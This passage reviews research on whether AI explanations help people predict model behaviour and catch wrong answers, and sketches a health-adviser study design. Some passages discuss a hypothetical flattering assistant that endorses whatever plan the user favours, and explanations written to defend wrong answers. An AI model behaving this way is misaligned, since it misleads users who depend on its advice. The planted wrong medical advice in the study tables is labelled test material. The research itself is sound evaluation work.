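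This result matters for training because developers build an approval reward from similar judgements. Raters would probably like the Casablanca explanation, which is accurate and leads neatly to its conclusion. But if plausible explanations are no better than others at helping users predict what a model will do, rewarding plausibility doesn't train the model to give explanations that help them predict it.

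However, Chen and colleagues did not train a model, and a correlation near zero gives no reason to think that approval makes explanations less predictive. Mayne and colleagues examined the open model Olmo 3 at several stages of training and found signs that its explanations became more predictive during post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually combines approval with other signals, so their result does not show what approval contributed.

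### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison by having 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions with and without its explanations. With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

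The small gain could be due to chance or to a second look. The much larger rise in confidence is concerning, because a user who feels sure what an assistant will do has less reason to check.

The results also depended on the type of new question. The explanation raised participants' accuracy from 76% to 82% when the new question added background facts, but barely changed it when a language model had written the question freely. Participants did worst when the new question reversed an assumption. For example, a question about whether the king of France had visited Berlin became one about whether a French president would go if France had no king. On these questions, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

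Participants' written reasons suggest why explanations helped only in some cases. Predictions improved when an explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. But a persuasive detail could mislead participants. One expected GPT-4 to call police officers' work dangerous because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. This was one of the cases where people abandoned a correct prediction after reading the explanation.

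Hong and Roth repeated the test with two language models as the predictors, and the gains looked far larger, at about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. These models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one condition, explanations raised the share of questions on which the weaker model guessed from 57% to 91%. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. Most of the gain therefore came from guessing more often, whereas people had to guess on every question with or without an explanation.

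The two studies also differ on whether a model can replace human predictors. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on the yes/no questions about as well as people agreed with one another. In Hong and Roth's study, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Larger studies with models as predictors

The study by Mayne and colleagues is much larger but used no human predictors. It covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers turned records from seven public datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each new question came from a second, closely similar record in the same dataset. In six datasets, the two records differed in at most two details, such as age and type of chest pain. This kept the cases realistic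 and reduced the need to guess what else a model knew.

Five other models made the predictions. They were right 64% to 75% of the time without explanations and 70% to 82% with them, depending on which model they were predicting. Explanations improved accuracy for all 18 predicted models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

The normalised gain varied widely by topic. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and said it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

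Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong. Mayne and colleagues call these "highly misleading", although the measure does not show whether the predictors would have been right without them. Randomness in the models' answers explains only a minority of the failures. The researchers questioned one model repeatedly and found that knowing its usual answers perfectly would have given a normalised gain of 91%, compared with 35% from its explanations.

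An explanation can also improve predictions without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. They interpret the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence of this in a different test, which trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

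In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) report that model predictors often solve the task themselves, which is another reason for caution about using them. The researchers asked language models to predict how other systems would classify texts, such as film reviews. They chose texts so that those systems had classified half correctly and half incorrectly, which meant a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the category names, and adding explanations changed little. The predictors were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better.

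People who know a subject can take the same shortcut. Poché and colleagues recommend including many cases that the AI gets wrong, because someone who relies only on knowing the right answer will fail to predict the AI's answer in those cases.

### Which kinds of explanation help

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared explanations that models write about themselves with *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to 1,204 other questions about the same passages. The gains are percentage-point increases in how often its predictions exactly matched the models' answers, and the ranges cover the three models.

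| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| The model's justification after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential parts of the passage, rewritten fluently by another model | About 2 |
| The most influential single word or fragment | About 0 |

The fluent rewriting helped far less than a stiff template that quoted the sentence, even though both used evidence from the same attribution method, which is a useful warning for designers. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain. In one pair, the reasoning noted that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question asked when that office was founded, so the explanation almost gave away the answer. Reasoning also helped GPT-5 mini predict models that had not written it. Llama 3's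 reasoning added 24 points when predicting Llama 3 and an average of 18 when predicting the other two models, so much of what helped must have been information about the passage.

Other studies found no such advantage. Chen and colleagues, like Hong and Roth before them, found that step-by-step reasoning and later justifications did about equally well. Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more predictive than their raw reasoning, which was about five times as long. A developer would have to compare the formats on the assistant's own task, preferably with people making the predictions.

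### When the answer is a paragraph

Most assistants reply in paragraphs, which nobody could predict word for word, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested whether particular points appeared. If an explanation says that a summary should include the key event, a reader should expect the summary of a new article about an opening ceremony to mention the ceremony. Student annotators checked GPT-4 Turbo's output for the points its explanations had led readers to expect. On average, 81% to 89% of these points appeared in news summaries, depending on the type of explanation, but only 51% to 59% appeared in answers to medical questions.

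The medical figures are less reliable because GPT-4 Turbo also had to split each explanation into points, and it did this correctly for only 57% of medical explanations. Medical advice is also harder to predict because one new detail can rightly change it. For example, someone with chest pain during exercise might get different advice after mentioning a new high-caffeine supplement. The woman on warfarin should not assume that an assistant that warned her about ibuprofen will also warn her about naproxen.

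Karvonen and colleagues avoid the difficulty by asking whether a specific change to the prompt would change a specific behaviour. In one of their cases, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. After they renamed two labels in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. The predictor has to say whether the renaming would affect how often the model makes this mistake. Similarly, a researcher could ask Ruth, "If you had said you needed the money next spring, would the assistant still have recommended the fund?"

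### Predicting a flatterer

Predicting what an AI will do is different from knowing whether its advice is right. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants predicted which species an image classifier would assign to a bird, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched the classifier's answer, even when that answer was wrong. A participant could therefore recognise the bird but mispredict the classifier's answer, or correctly predict a wrong answer without recognising the bird.

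Suppose Ruth's assistant praises whatever plan she seems to favour. After a few conversations she could predict its answers perfectly, and an explanation such as "I recommended the fund because you sounded keen on it" would have a precision of 100%. But she could still lose part of her deposit by following the advice.

A prediction test can nevertheless show whether users have noticed the flattery. Karvonen and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion to each. They asked models whether their verdicts would change if that opinion were removed. A researcher could similarly ask Ruth whether the assistant would have recommended the savings account if she had sounded keen on it instead. If she correctly says yes, she has learned that the assistant's agreement is poor evidence for her plan, though she may still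 be unable to tell which account is better for her.

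## Testing whether a user can tell good advice from bad

To find out whether users like Ruth can tell good advice from bad, a researcher has to show them some of each.

Suppose a pharmacist collects an AI's answers to twenty questions about taking painkillers with warfarin. Ten answers are right and ten are wrong. One of the wrong answers is that ibuprofen is safe as long as you take it with food. Users read each answer with its explanation and say whether they think the answer is right. They are now scored against the truth, so the pharmacist has to check the answer key against reliable sources before anyone takes the test.

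Two groups see the same answers with explanations in different styles. On average, they accept this many:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Style A** | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| **Style B** | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 20 |

Both styles have an acceptance rate of 70%, and a survey might find that both groups trust the AI equally. But readers of style B accept dangerous advice as readily as good advice. If the developer made style B more persuasive, these readers might accept nine of each. Acceptance would rise to 90%, but they would believe two more wrong answers.

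The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that users judge to be right, is 50% for style A and 70% for style B. Researchers also need the share of right answers that users accept, because someone who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but gets no use out of the AI. Counting correct judgements combines both measures, but it can mislead when most answers are right. If 18 of the 20 answers had been right, a user who accepted everything would have scored 90%.

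The answers must also be hard to judge without the explanation. *ReTrace* (2025) compared ways to display an AI's reasoning, but people judged 89% to 94% of answers correctly with every display, which left almost no room for one to outperform another. A user may also accept an answer only because she had already reached it herself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases where a person's initial decision differed from the AI's.

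### Separating judgement from willingness to agree

Two things determine how many answers of each kind a user accepts. One is how well she separates right answers from wrong ones, which psychologists call sensitivity. The other is how inclined she is to say "right" to everything, which they call response bias. Signal detection theory measures them separately. Let $H$ be the share of right answers she accepts and $F$ her false acceptance rate. In the notation of *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026),

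$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A sensitivity ($d'$) of 0 means the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative bias ($c$) means she leans towards accepting answers, and a positive bias means she leans towards rejecting them.

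For style A, $z(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.5)$ is 0, which gives a sensitivity of 1.28 and a bias of −0.64. For style B, the sensitivity is 0 and the bias is −0.52. The groups lean towards acceptance to a similar degree, but only readers of style A can tell the answers apart.

Researchers should state what they count as a hit, because the choice reverses the sign of $c$, although it doesn't change $d'$. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts correcting an error as a hit, whereas here a hit means accepting a right answer.

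The formulas fail when someone accepts all or none of the answers of one kind (correct or wrong), because $z$ is then infinite. This happens often when each person sees only a few wrong answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding a half to the number of answers accepted and one to the total, so a user who accepts none of four wrong answers gets a rate of 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%. It also recommends estimating sensitivity across several items.

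A lean towards acceptance is reasonable when the AI is usually right and errors do little harm, as with film recommendations. The woman on warfarin should be stricter, because wrongly accepting advice could cause a bleed, while wrongly doubting it would probably lead only to a phone call to the pharmacist. Low sensitivity is harder to excuse, because a user who can't tell which answers are wrong can't make up for it by being more cautious.

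### An experiment with five kinds of explanation

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati ran this kind of test with problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation but would usually be unable to solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set.

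They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote after being told to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace, the text it generated while working on the problem;
- the answer with a short summary of that trace;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, giving reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not.

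Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. After each judgement, those who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What participants saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | not asked |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
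| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Recall is the share of right answers that participants accepted, which is $H$ in the formulas above. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct. Nobody's accuracy was much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

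The helpfulness ratings would have been a poor guide to choosing an explanation. Participants rated the one-sided explanation most helpful, although it came from a model that had not solved the problem and had been instructed to defend the answer. They rated the reasoning trace least helpful, although people who saw it judged answers as accurately as any other group. Participants who called a trace helpful had accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. Those who called it unhelpful had accepted only 35.6% but judged 66.7% correctly. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

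### Working out sensitivity from the table

The published table does not include sensitivity or bias, but readers can calculate both from precision and recall. Take the one-sided explanation and imagine 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Participants accepted 75 of the right answers. Those 75 made up 56.2% of everything they accepted, so they accepted about 133 answers in all, of which about 58 were wrong. In general, when half of the answers are right,

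$$F = H \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the one-sided explanation, this gives 0.75 × 0.438 ÷ 0.562, or 58.5%. Since $z(0.75)$ is 0.67 and $z(0.585)$ is 0.21, sensitivity is 0.46 and bias is −0.44. The same calculation for every condition gives these results:

| What participants saw | False acceptance rate | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Bias ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.4% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
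| One-sided explanation | 58.5% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 55.3% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 52.0% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Two-sided explanation | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

These figures are calculated from the published table. Of these, the researchers report only the false acceptance rates, which they list separately as "misjudgment", and their rates are within 1.5 points of the ones above.

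One-sided explanations and reasoning traces made people more willing to accept answers (a more negative bias), while two-sided explanations barely changed that willingness. But sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was higher with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and slightly higher with reasoning traces than with two-sided explanations.

### Do only two-sided explanations help?

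Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The first claim fits the bias figures, but the second doesn't fit the sensitivity figures, because the trace matched the two-sided explanation on accuracy and scored slightly higher on $d'$.

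They also write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their own table, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% with the various explanations. They attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but that was the same in the other conditions. On the false acceptance rate, which fits their argument better, only the one-sided explanation was clearly worse than no explanation, by about four or five points.

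False trust is also hard to compare between studies because it depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, and people who saw only the answer had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their false trust would have fallen from about 47% to about 9%, even though they would have been no better at spotting errors.

The significance tests do not support the claim about two-sided explanations either. In a model that allowed for differences between people and between problems, people who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging correctly than people who saw both sides. If there were no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 3% of the time (p = 0.032). The same model showed no significant difference between the trace and the two-sided explanation (p = 0.933). The researchers do not report a direct test of the trace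 against the answer alone, but their odds ratios imply that the trace had the same advantage over it as the two-sided explanation did.

Even the advantage over showing only the answer is uncertain. In a simple comparison of accuracy rates, it is 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +17.0. The 3% figure comes from one of four accuracy comparisons and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. If every judgement counts as independent, each sensitivity figure in the table has a margin of error of about ±0.36, as large as the gap between the best format and no explanation.

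The paper's best evidence for two-sided explanations comes from a narrower comparison. When the AI was wrong, the odds of accepting its answer were 1.73 times as high for people who read a one-sided explanation as for people who read both sides (p = 0.017). That is a good reason to avoid explanations that only defend the answer, though this result would not remain significant after the same correction either. The two-sided format also allowed up to twice as much text, so the extra reading may explain some of the difference.

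The published example of a two-sided explanation contains little information about the problem itself. R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and the case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve the result, but no actual ones. These warnings might make people more careful, but they would apply equally well to right and wrong answers.

The results also varied with how much people already knew. Those who said they knew how to solve a problem judged the AI most accurately when they saw only its answer (80.0%) and least accurately with a two-sided explanation (61.5%). Those who thought they could solve it given time did best with the two-sided explanation (64.0%), and those who could not solve it did best with the trace (58.9%). In the middle group, false trust was highest with no explanation (51.0%), followed by summaries (44.9%). These subgroups are smaller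 than the full conditions, so their rankings are even less certain.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) also offers some support for showing both sides. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers were more accurate on questions where the model's own guess was wrong. But the arguments could have made people more sceptical of all the model's guesses, so this result doesn't show that they got better at telling right guesses from wrong ones.

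### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

Some explanations do help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. All four groups of students saw its answers. One group also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations, another saw a human expert's explanations, and a third saw the probability that the model assigned to each option.

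| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.85 |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.26 |

Recovery means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the correct one. Students could fail to recover by rejecting the AI's answer but choosing another wrong one, so the false acceptance rate with ChatGPT-5's explanations was at most 52.5%. The table does not show how many students did this, so it can't be used to calculate $d'$.

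ChatGPT-5's explanations led students to agree more often with the AI's right answers and to recover more often from its wrong ones. Greater willingness to agree cannot explain both, because it would have made students recover from wrong answers less often. Students with these explanations were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, while the other groups would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

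Here, the group of students that rated its understanding highest was also the most accurate, so a developer who chose the format with the best ratings would have chosen correctly.

The result still needs repeating. Each group had only 20 students, and recovery was measured on the same four wrong answers, so a visible flaw in one or two of the explanations could have made a large difference. The paper also gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. However, the raw difference looks fairly solid. Students recovered in 38 of 80 cases with ChatGPT-5's explanation and in 22 of 80 with the answer alone, a gap that chance would seldom produce if the cases were independent.

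The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

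In a second study with 100 people, those given a language model's explanation agreed with 84.2% of right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%, although the differences in recovery were not statistically significant. Both groups rated their understanding above 4 out of 5, so ratings that matched performance on one task were misleading on another.

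Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions better than visual ones. A reader can reread the sentences that an LSAT explanation refers to, but someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate words back into shapes. The two studies also used different AI models, so comparing them cannot establish why their results differed.

### Giving readers something to check

Readers' ability to check an explanation seems to matter more than how well it reads. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters of them also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

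Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and an exploratory analysis found that much of the extra reliance with explanations was on wrong predictions. A reader can confirm that a student studies five to ten hours a week and still not know whether the student passed.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call the property that these explanations lacked *error verifiability*. An explanation has it if it helps a reader to judge correctly whether the answer is right. They measure it by sorting cases into four groups, according to whether the AI was right and whether the reader could tell without the explanation:

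| AI's answer | Reader's judgement without the explanation | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Leave the judgement unchanged |
| Right | Incorrect | Show that the answer is right |
| Wrong | Correct | Leave the judgement unchanged |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Reveal the error |

The score is the reader's accuracy with the explanation, averaged equally across the four groups. Someone who accepts everything gets 100% in the first two groups and 0% in the other two, so they score 50% no matter how often the AI is right. Equal weighting also keeps easy cases, which readers could have judged without help, from dominating the result.

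In the human study, nineteen undergraduates judged solutions to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped people who could already check the answers well.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the human readers with three language models for the larger experiments, after the models agreed moderately well with the undergraduates (a kappa of about 0.5). Neither larger models nor post-training reliably made errors easier to catch. On grade-school mathematics, rewriting explanations as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language lowered the score for all three models tested, by up to eight percentage points. Rewriting the AI's least confident explanations to sound uncertain had little effect, because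 the models were often confident even when they were wrong.

Adding new information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 2 to 8 points. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones in the text, which raised the score by 3 to 9 points. The second method requires a more reliable source than the AI being checked, and a developer who has one might do better to let that source answer the question. The judges in these experiments were also models, so people may respond differently to the warnings.

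Better presentation can help people when the material they need to check is already in front of them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Most of the solutions contained one error. Some students read the solutions as ordinary text, while others used interactive versions that presented them as highlighted steps, lines of code or a diagram, with colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem.

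Students correctly judged 73.5% of the solutions presented as ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% of those in the interactive versions. But because nine of every ten solutions were wrong, a student who said "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The higher scores could therefore reflect greater suspicion instead of better judgement. The researchers chose this mix to cover nine types of error without tiring the students.

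Their other measure, how often students identified the step containing the error, is more convincing because being more suspicious would not by itself raise students' scores much. Students found the right step 66.1% of the time in ordinary text and 85.2% in the diagram. The solutions had four to seven steps, so guessing would have produced much lower scores. The improvement may not extend to harder material, since the problems used grade-school arithmetic, which undergraduates can check once they see which numbers went into each step.

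People can accept a bad result when the process looks sensible and they cannot check the steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people judged whether an AI agent had completed tasks on a computer. Several accepted wrong outcomes because the agent's steps seemed logical. When the outcome was wrong, participants judged correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a display focused on the outcome. The study did not balance its tasks between conditions, so differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap.

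Directing users' attention to the AI's assumptions may also help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that encourage people to think critically about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People missed errors least often in the group given prompts about the plan's assumptions and most often in the group given "what if" prompts. Any such comparison should score missed errors separately from needless corrections, as this study did. Detecting an error and fixing it also need separate scores. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) recorded both whether people recognised wrong answers and whether their feedback led the AI to a correct one.

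The assistant could help the woman on warfarin check its advice by quoting what the leaflet in her warfarin box says about ibuprofen and telling her where to find the passage. If the advice was wrong, she could then find out before taking the tablet, whereas a longer argument that ibuprofen is safe with food would only give her more to agree with. The pharmacist could test whether the quotations help by giving them to half of the users and comparing how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

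## Designing a study that combines these tests

The pharmacist's test would show whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones, but not whether they could apply an explanation to another drug or remember it two weeks later. One study can measure all three if it does so in the right order. Suppose a health service has an AI health adviser and wants to know whether adding a teach-back would help.

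### Three groups and four consultations

The researcher randomly assigns adults to one of three groups:

- no explanation: the adviser makes a recommendation and gives no reasons;
- usual explanation: the adviser also gives its reasons;
- teach-back: the adviser gives the same reasons, asks participants to restate them, and explains again whatever they got wrong.

The main comparison is between the last two groups. To give both groups the same amount of time, participants who get the usual explanation keep it in front of them and can ask the adviser questions for as long as an average teach-back takes.

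The group with no explanation shows how well people do with only the recommendation and their prior knowledge. Without this group, the researcher would credit the explanation with knowledge participants already had. Testing everyone beforehand would also measure prior knowledge, but it would tell participants what to look for.

Each participant has four consultations, and the researcher plants wrong advice in two of them. The topics are unrelated, so that good advice on one can't expose an error in another.

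| Topic | Right advice | Planted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Painkillers with warfarin | Take paracetamol, and avoid ibuprofen and other anti-inflammatories. | Ibuprofen is safe if you take it with food. |
| Asthma | Keep using the brown inhaler when you feel well. | Stop the brown inhaler once your chest clears. |
| A heavy cold | Don't take paracetamol tablets with a cold remedy that already contains paracetamol. | You can take both, because they treat different things. |
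| A burn from a hot pan | Cool it under running water for 20 minutes. | Hold ice on it for 20 minutes. |

The researcher rotates the errors so that the advice on each topic is wrong for half of every group, and shuffles the order of the topics. The wrong advice comes with explanations as long and fluent as those for the right advice. In the teach-back group, the adviser also checks that participants have understood the wrong advice. Restating a bad argument might help people notice its flaws or might entrench it in their minds, and the health service needs to know which.

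The study should exclude anyone who takes warfarin or has asthma, because they might act on the false advice. Participants have to imagine the situation instead. The European Commission's guideline, which Kosovo's medicines regulator publishes as *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), allows companies that test medicine leaflets in Europe to do the same. However, people with nothing at stake can't be tested properly for appreciation. The study also leaves out prediction, because the researcher wrote the wrong advice and participants can't learn from it how the adviser really behaves.

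### The order of the questions

After each consultation, the advice and explanation disappear from the screen. The participant then:

1. gives the adviser a thumbs up or down, and says whether the advice is right and whether she would follow it;
2. restates the advice and the reasons for it in her own words;
3. answers one recall question and two application questions;
4. rates how well she understood.

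Acceptance comes first because comprehension questions direct attention. Someone who has just answered a question about naproxen may start to wonder about ibuprofen.

*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026) measured both comprehension and acceptance. The study gave 122 people recommendations for leisure activities, such as a film or a concert, each with an explanation of six fixed sentences. Only the order of the sentences varied. Participants answered 86.5% of the comprehension questions correctly when the order followed what they had emphasised in their own earlier writing, compared with 63.9% to 73.0% for three other orders. The order had no reliable effect on whether they accepted the recommendations, so a study that recorded only acceptance would have missed the difference in comprehension.

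This arrangement fully protects only the first consultation, because by the second, participants know that questions are coming and may read more carefully. Because the topics appear in random order, the researcher can check for this by comparing acceptance in the first consultation with acceptance in later ones.

The restatement comes before the other questions because a question can give away information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns about this in its guidance *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010). For example, a question that mentions bleeding would give the participant a reason they may have forgotten.

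The thumbs up or down records the same thing as an ordinary feedback button. The rating at the end records what participants think of their understanding after trying to use it. Keeping both lets the researcher check whether either one correlates with the test scores.

Hiding the explanation makes the scores depend on memory as well as comprehension, as Munduku acknowledges. The FDA's label studies let people look at the label while they answer, which makes sense because the label stays on the box. Users of a health adviser often have to act from memory, so this study hides the explanation during the test.

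### The second test and the debriefing

Two weeks later, participants answer new application questions from memory about the two topics on which they received correct advice. They then reread the original recommendation and any explanation, and may change their answers. Those who correct a mistake after rereading had probably forgotten the point, while those who repeat it probably never understood. The researcher leaves the rereading until the second session because an extra reading in the first would inflate the delayed scores.

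Because the two wrong recommendations are medical advice, the researcher corrects them before the first session ends instead of waiting two weeks. The researcher identifies them, gives the right advice with the reasons, and asks participants to restate it as a teach-back. Anyone who leaves early sees the corrections on the exit page and also receives them by message.

The consent form warns participants that the adviser makes mistakes and that they should not act on its advice before the debriefing. The warning will make people more suspicious than ordinary users, but all three groups receive it. At the second session, the researcher also asks about the corrected topics, in case anyone remembers the false advice but has forgotten the correction. An ethics committee should approve all of this in advance.

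### Marking the restatements

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) recommends using more than one measure of what users understand, because the measures can disagree. In one study it cites, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. This is a good reason to collect both restatements and answers to questions.

The guide also includes a checklist that researchers who did not build the system should use to judge explanations in advance. In this study, that would guard against comparing the teach-back with an unusually poor "usual explanation".

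To mark free answers, Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking an expert's explanation into separate statements and calculating what share of them appear in the user's version. For the right advice about warfarin, the list might be:

- take paracetamol;
- avoid ibuprofen;
- avoid other anti-inflammatories too;
- the reason is a higher risk of bleeding.

A simple count gives these points equal weight. A participant who remembered all but the third would score 75% and might still take the naproxen. The written rubric should therefore identify the essential points, include examples of acceptable and unacceptable wording, and fail any restatement that contradicts an essential point.

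Two people mark every restatement separately, without knowing which group it came from. Suppose they mark 100 restatements as follows:

| | Marker B: pass | Marker B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marker A: pass** | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| **Marker A: fail** | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| **Total** | 68 | 32 | 100 |

They agree on 62 + 24 = 86 restatements, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each marker had handed out the same number of passes at random, both would have passed 0.70 × 0.68 = 47.6% and both would have failed 0.30 × 0.32 = 9.6%, for a total of 57.2%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

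$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.572}{1 - 0.572} = 0.67$$

This is well above the 0.46 that physicians reached when they judged competence using specific legal standards. The markers should still discuss and settle the 14 disagreements before learning who was in which group, and report the kappa from before the discussion.

Kappa can be low even when markers rarely disagree. If both had passed 90 restatements, both had failed 2, and they had disagreed on the other 8, with each marker passing 4, they would have agreed 92% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.29. With so few failures, the markers have hardly shown that they can recognise one, so researchers should publish the whole table of the markers' decisions.

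Specific criteria probably help raters agree. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) had two people rate survey answers on five-point scales. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72 on how likely it was that a chatbot had written the answer but only 0.47 on how detailed the answer was. "How well did she understand?" is at least as vague as "How detailed is this?", whereas "Did she say to avoid other anti-inflammatories?" has a yes-or-no answer.

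### Using a model to write or mark the test

In *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*, Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 one example, then had it write multiple-choice questions from cancer trial consent forms. Crowdsourced workers checked the results. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, the questions agreed with the human annotations more than 85% of the time, and errors arose when the model went beyond the source text.

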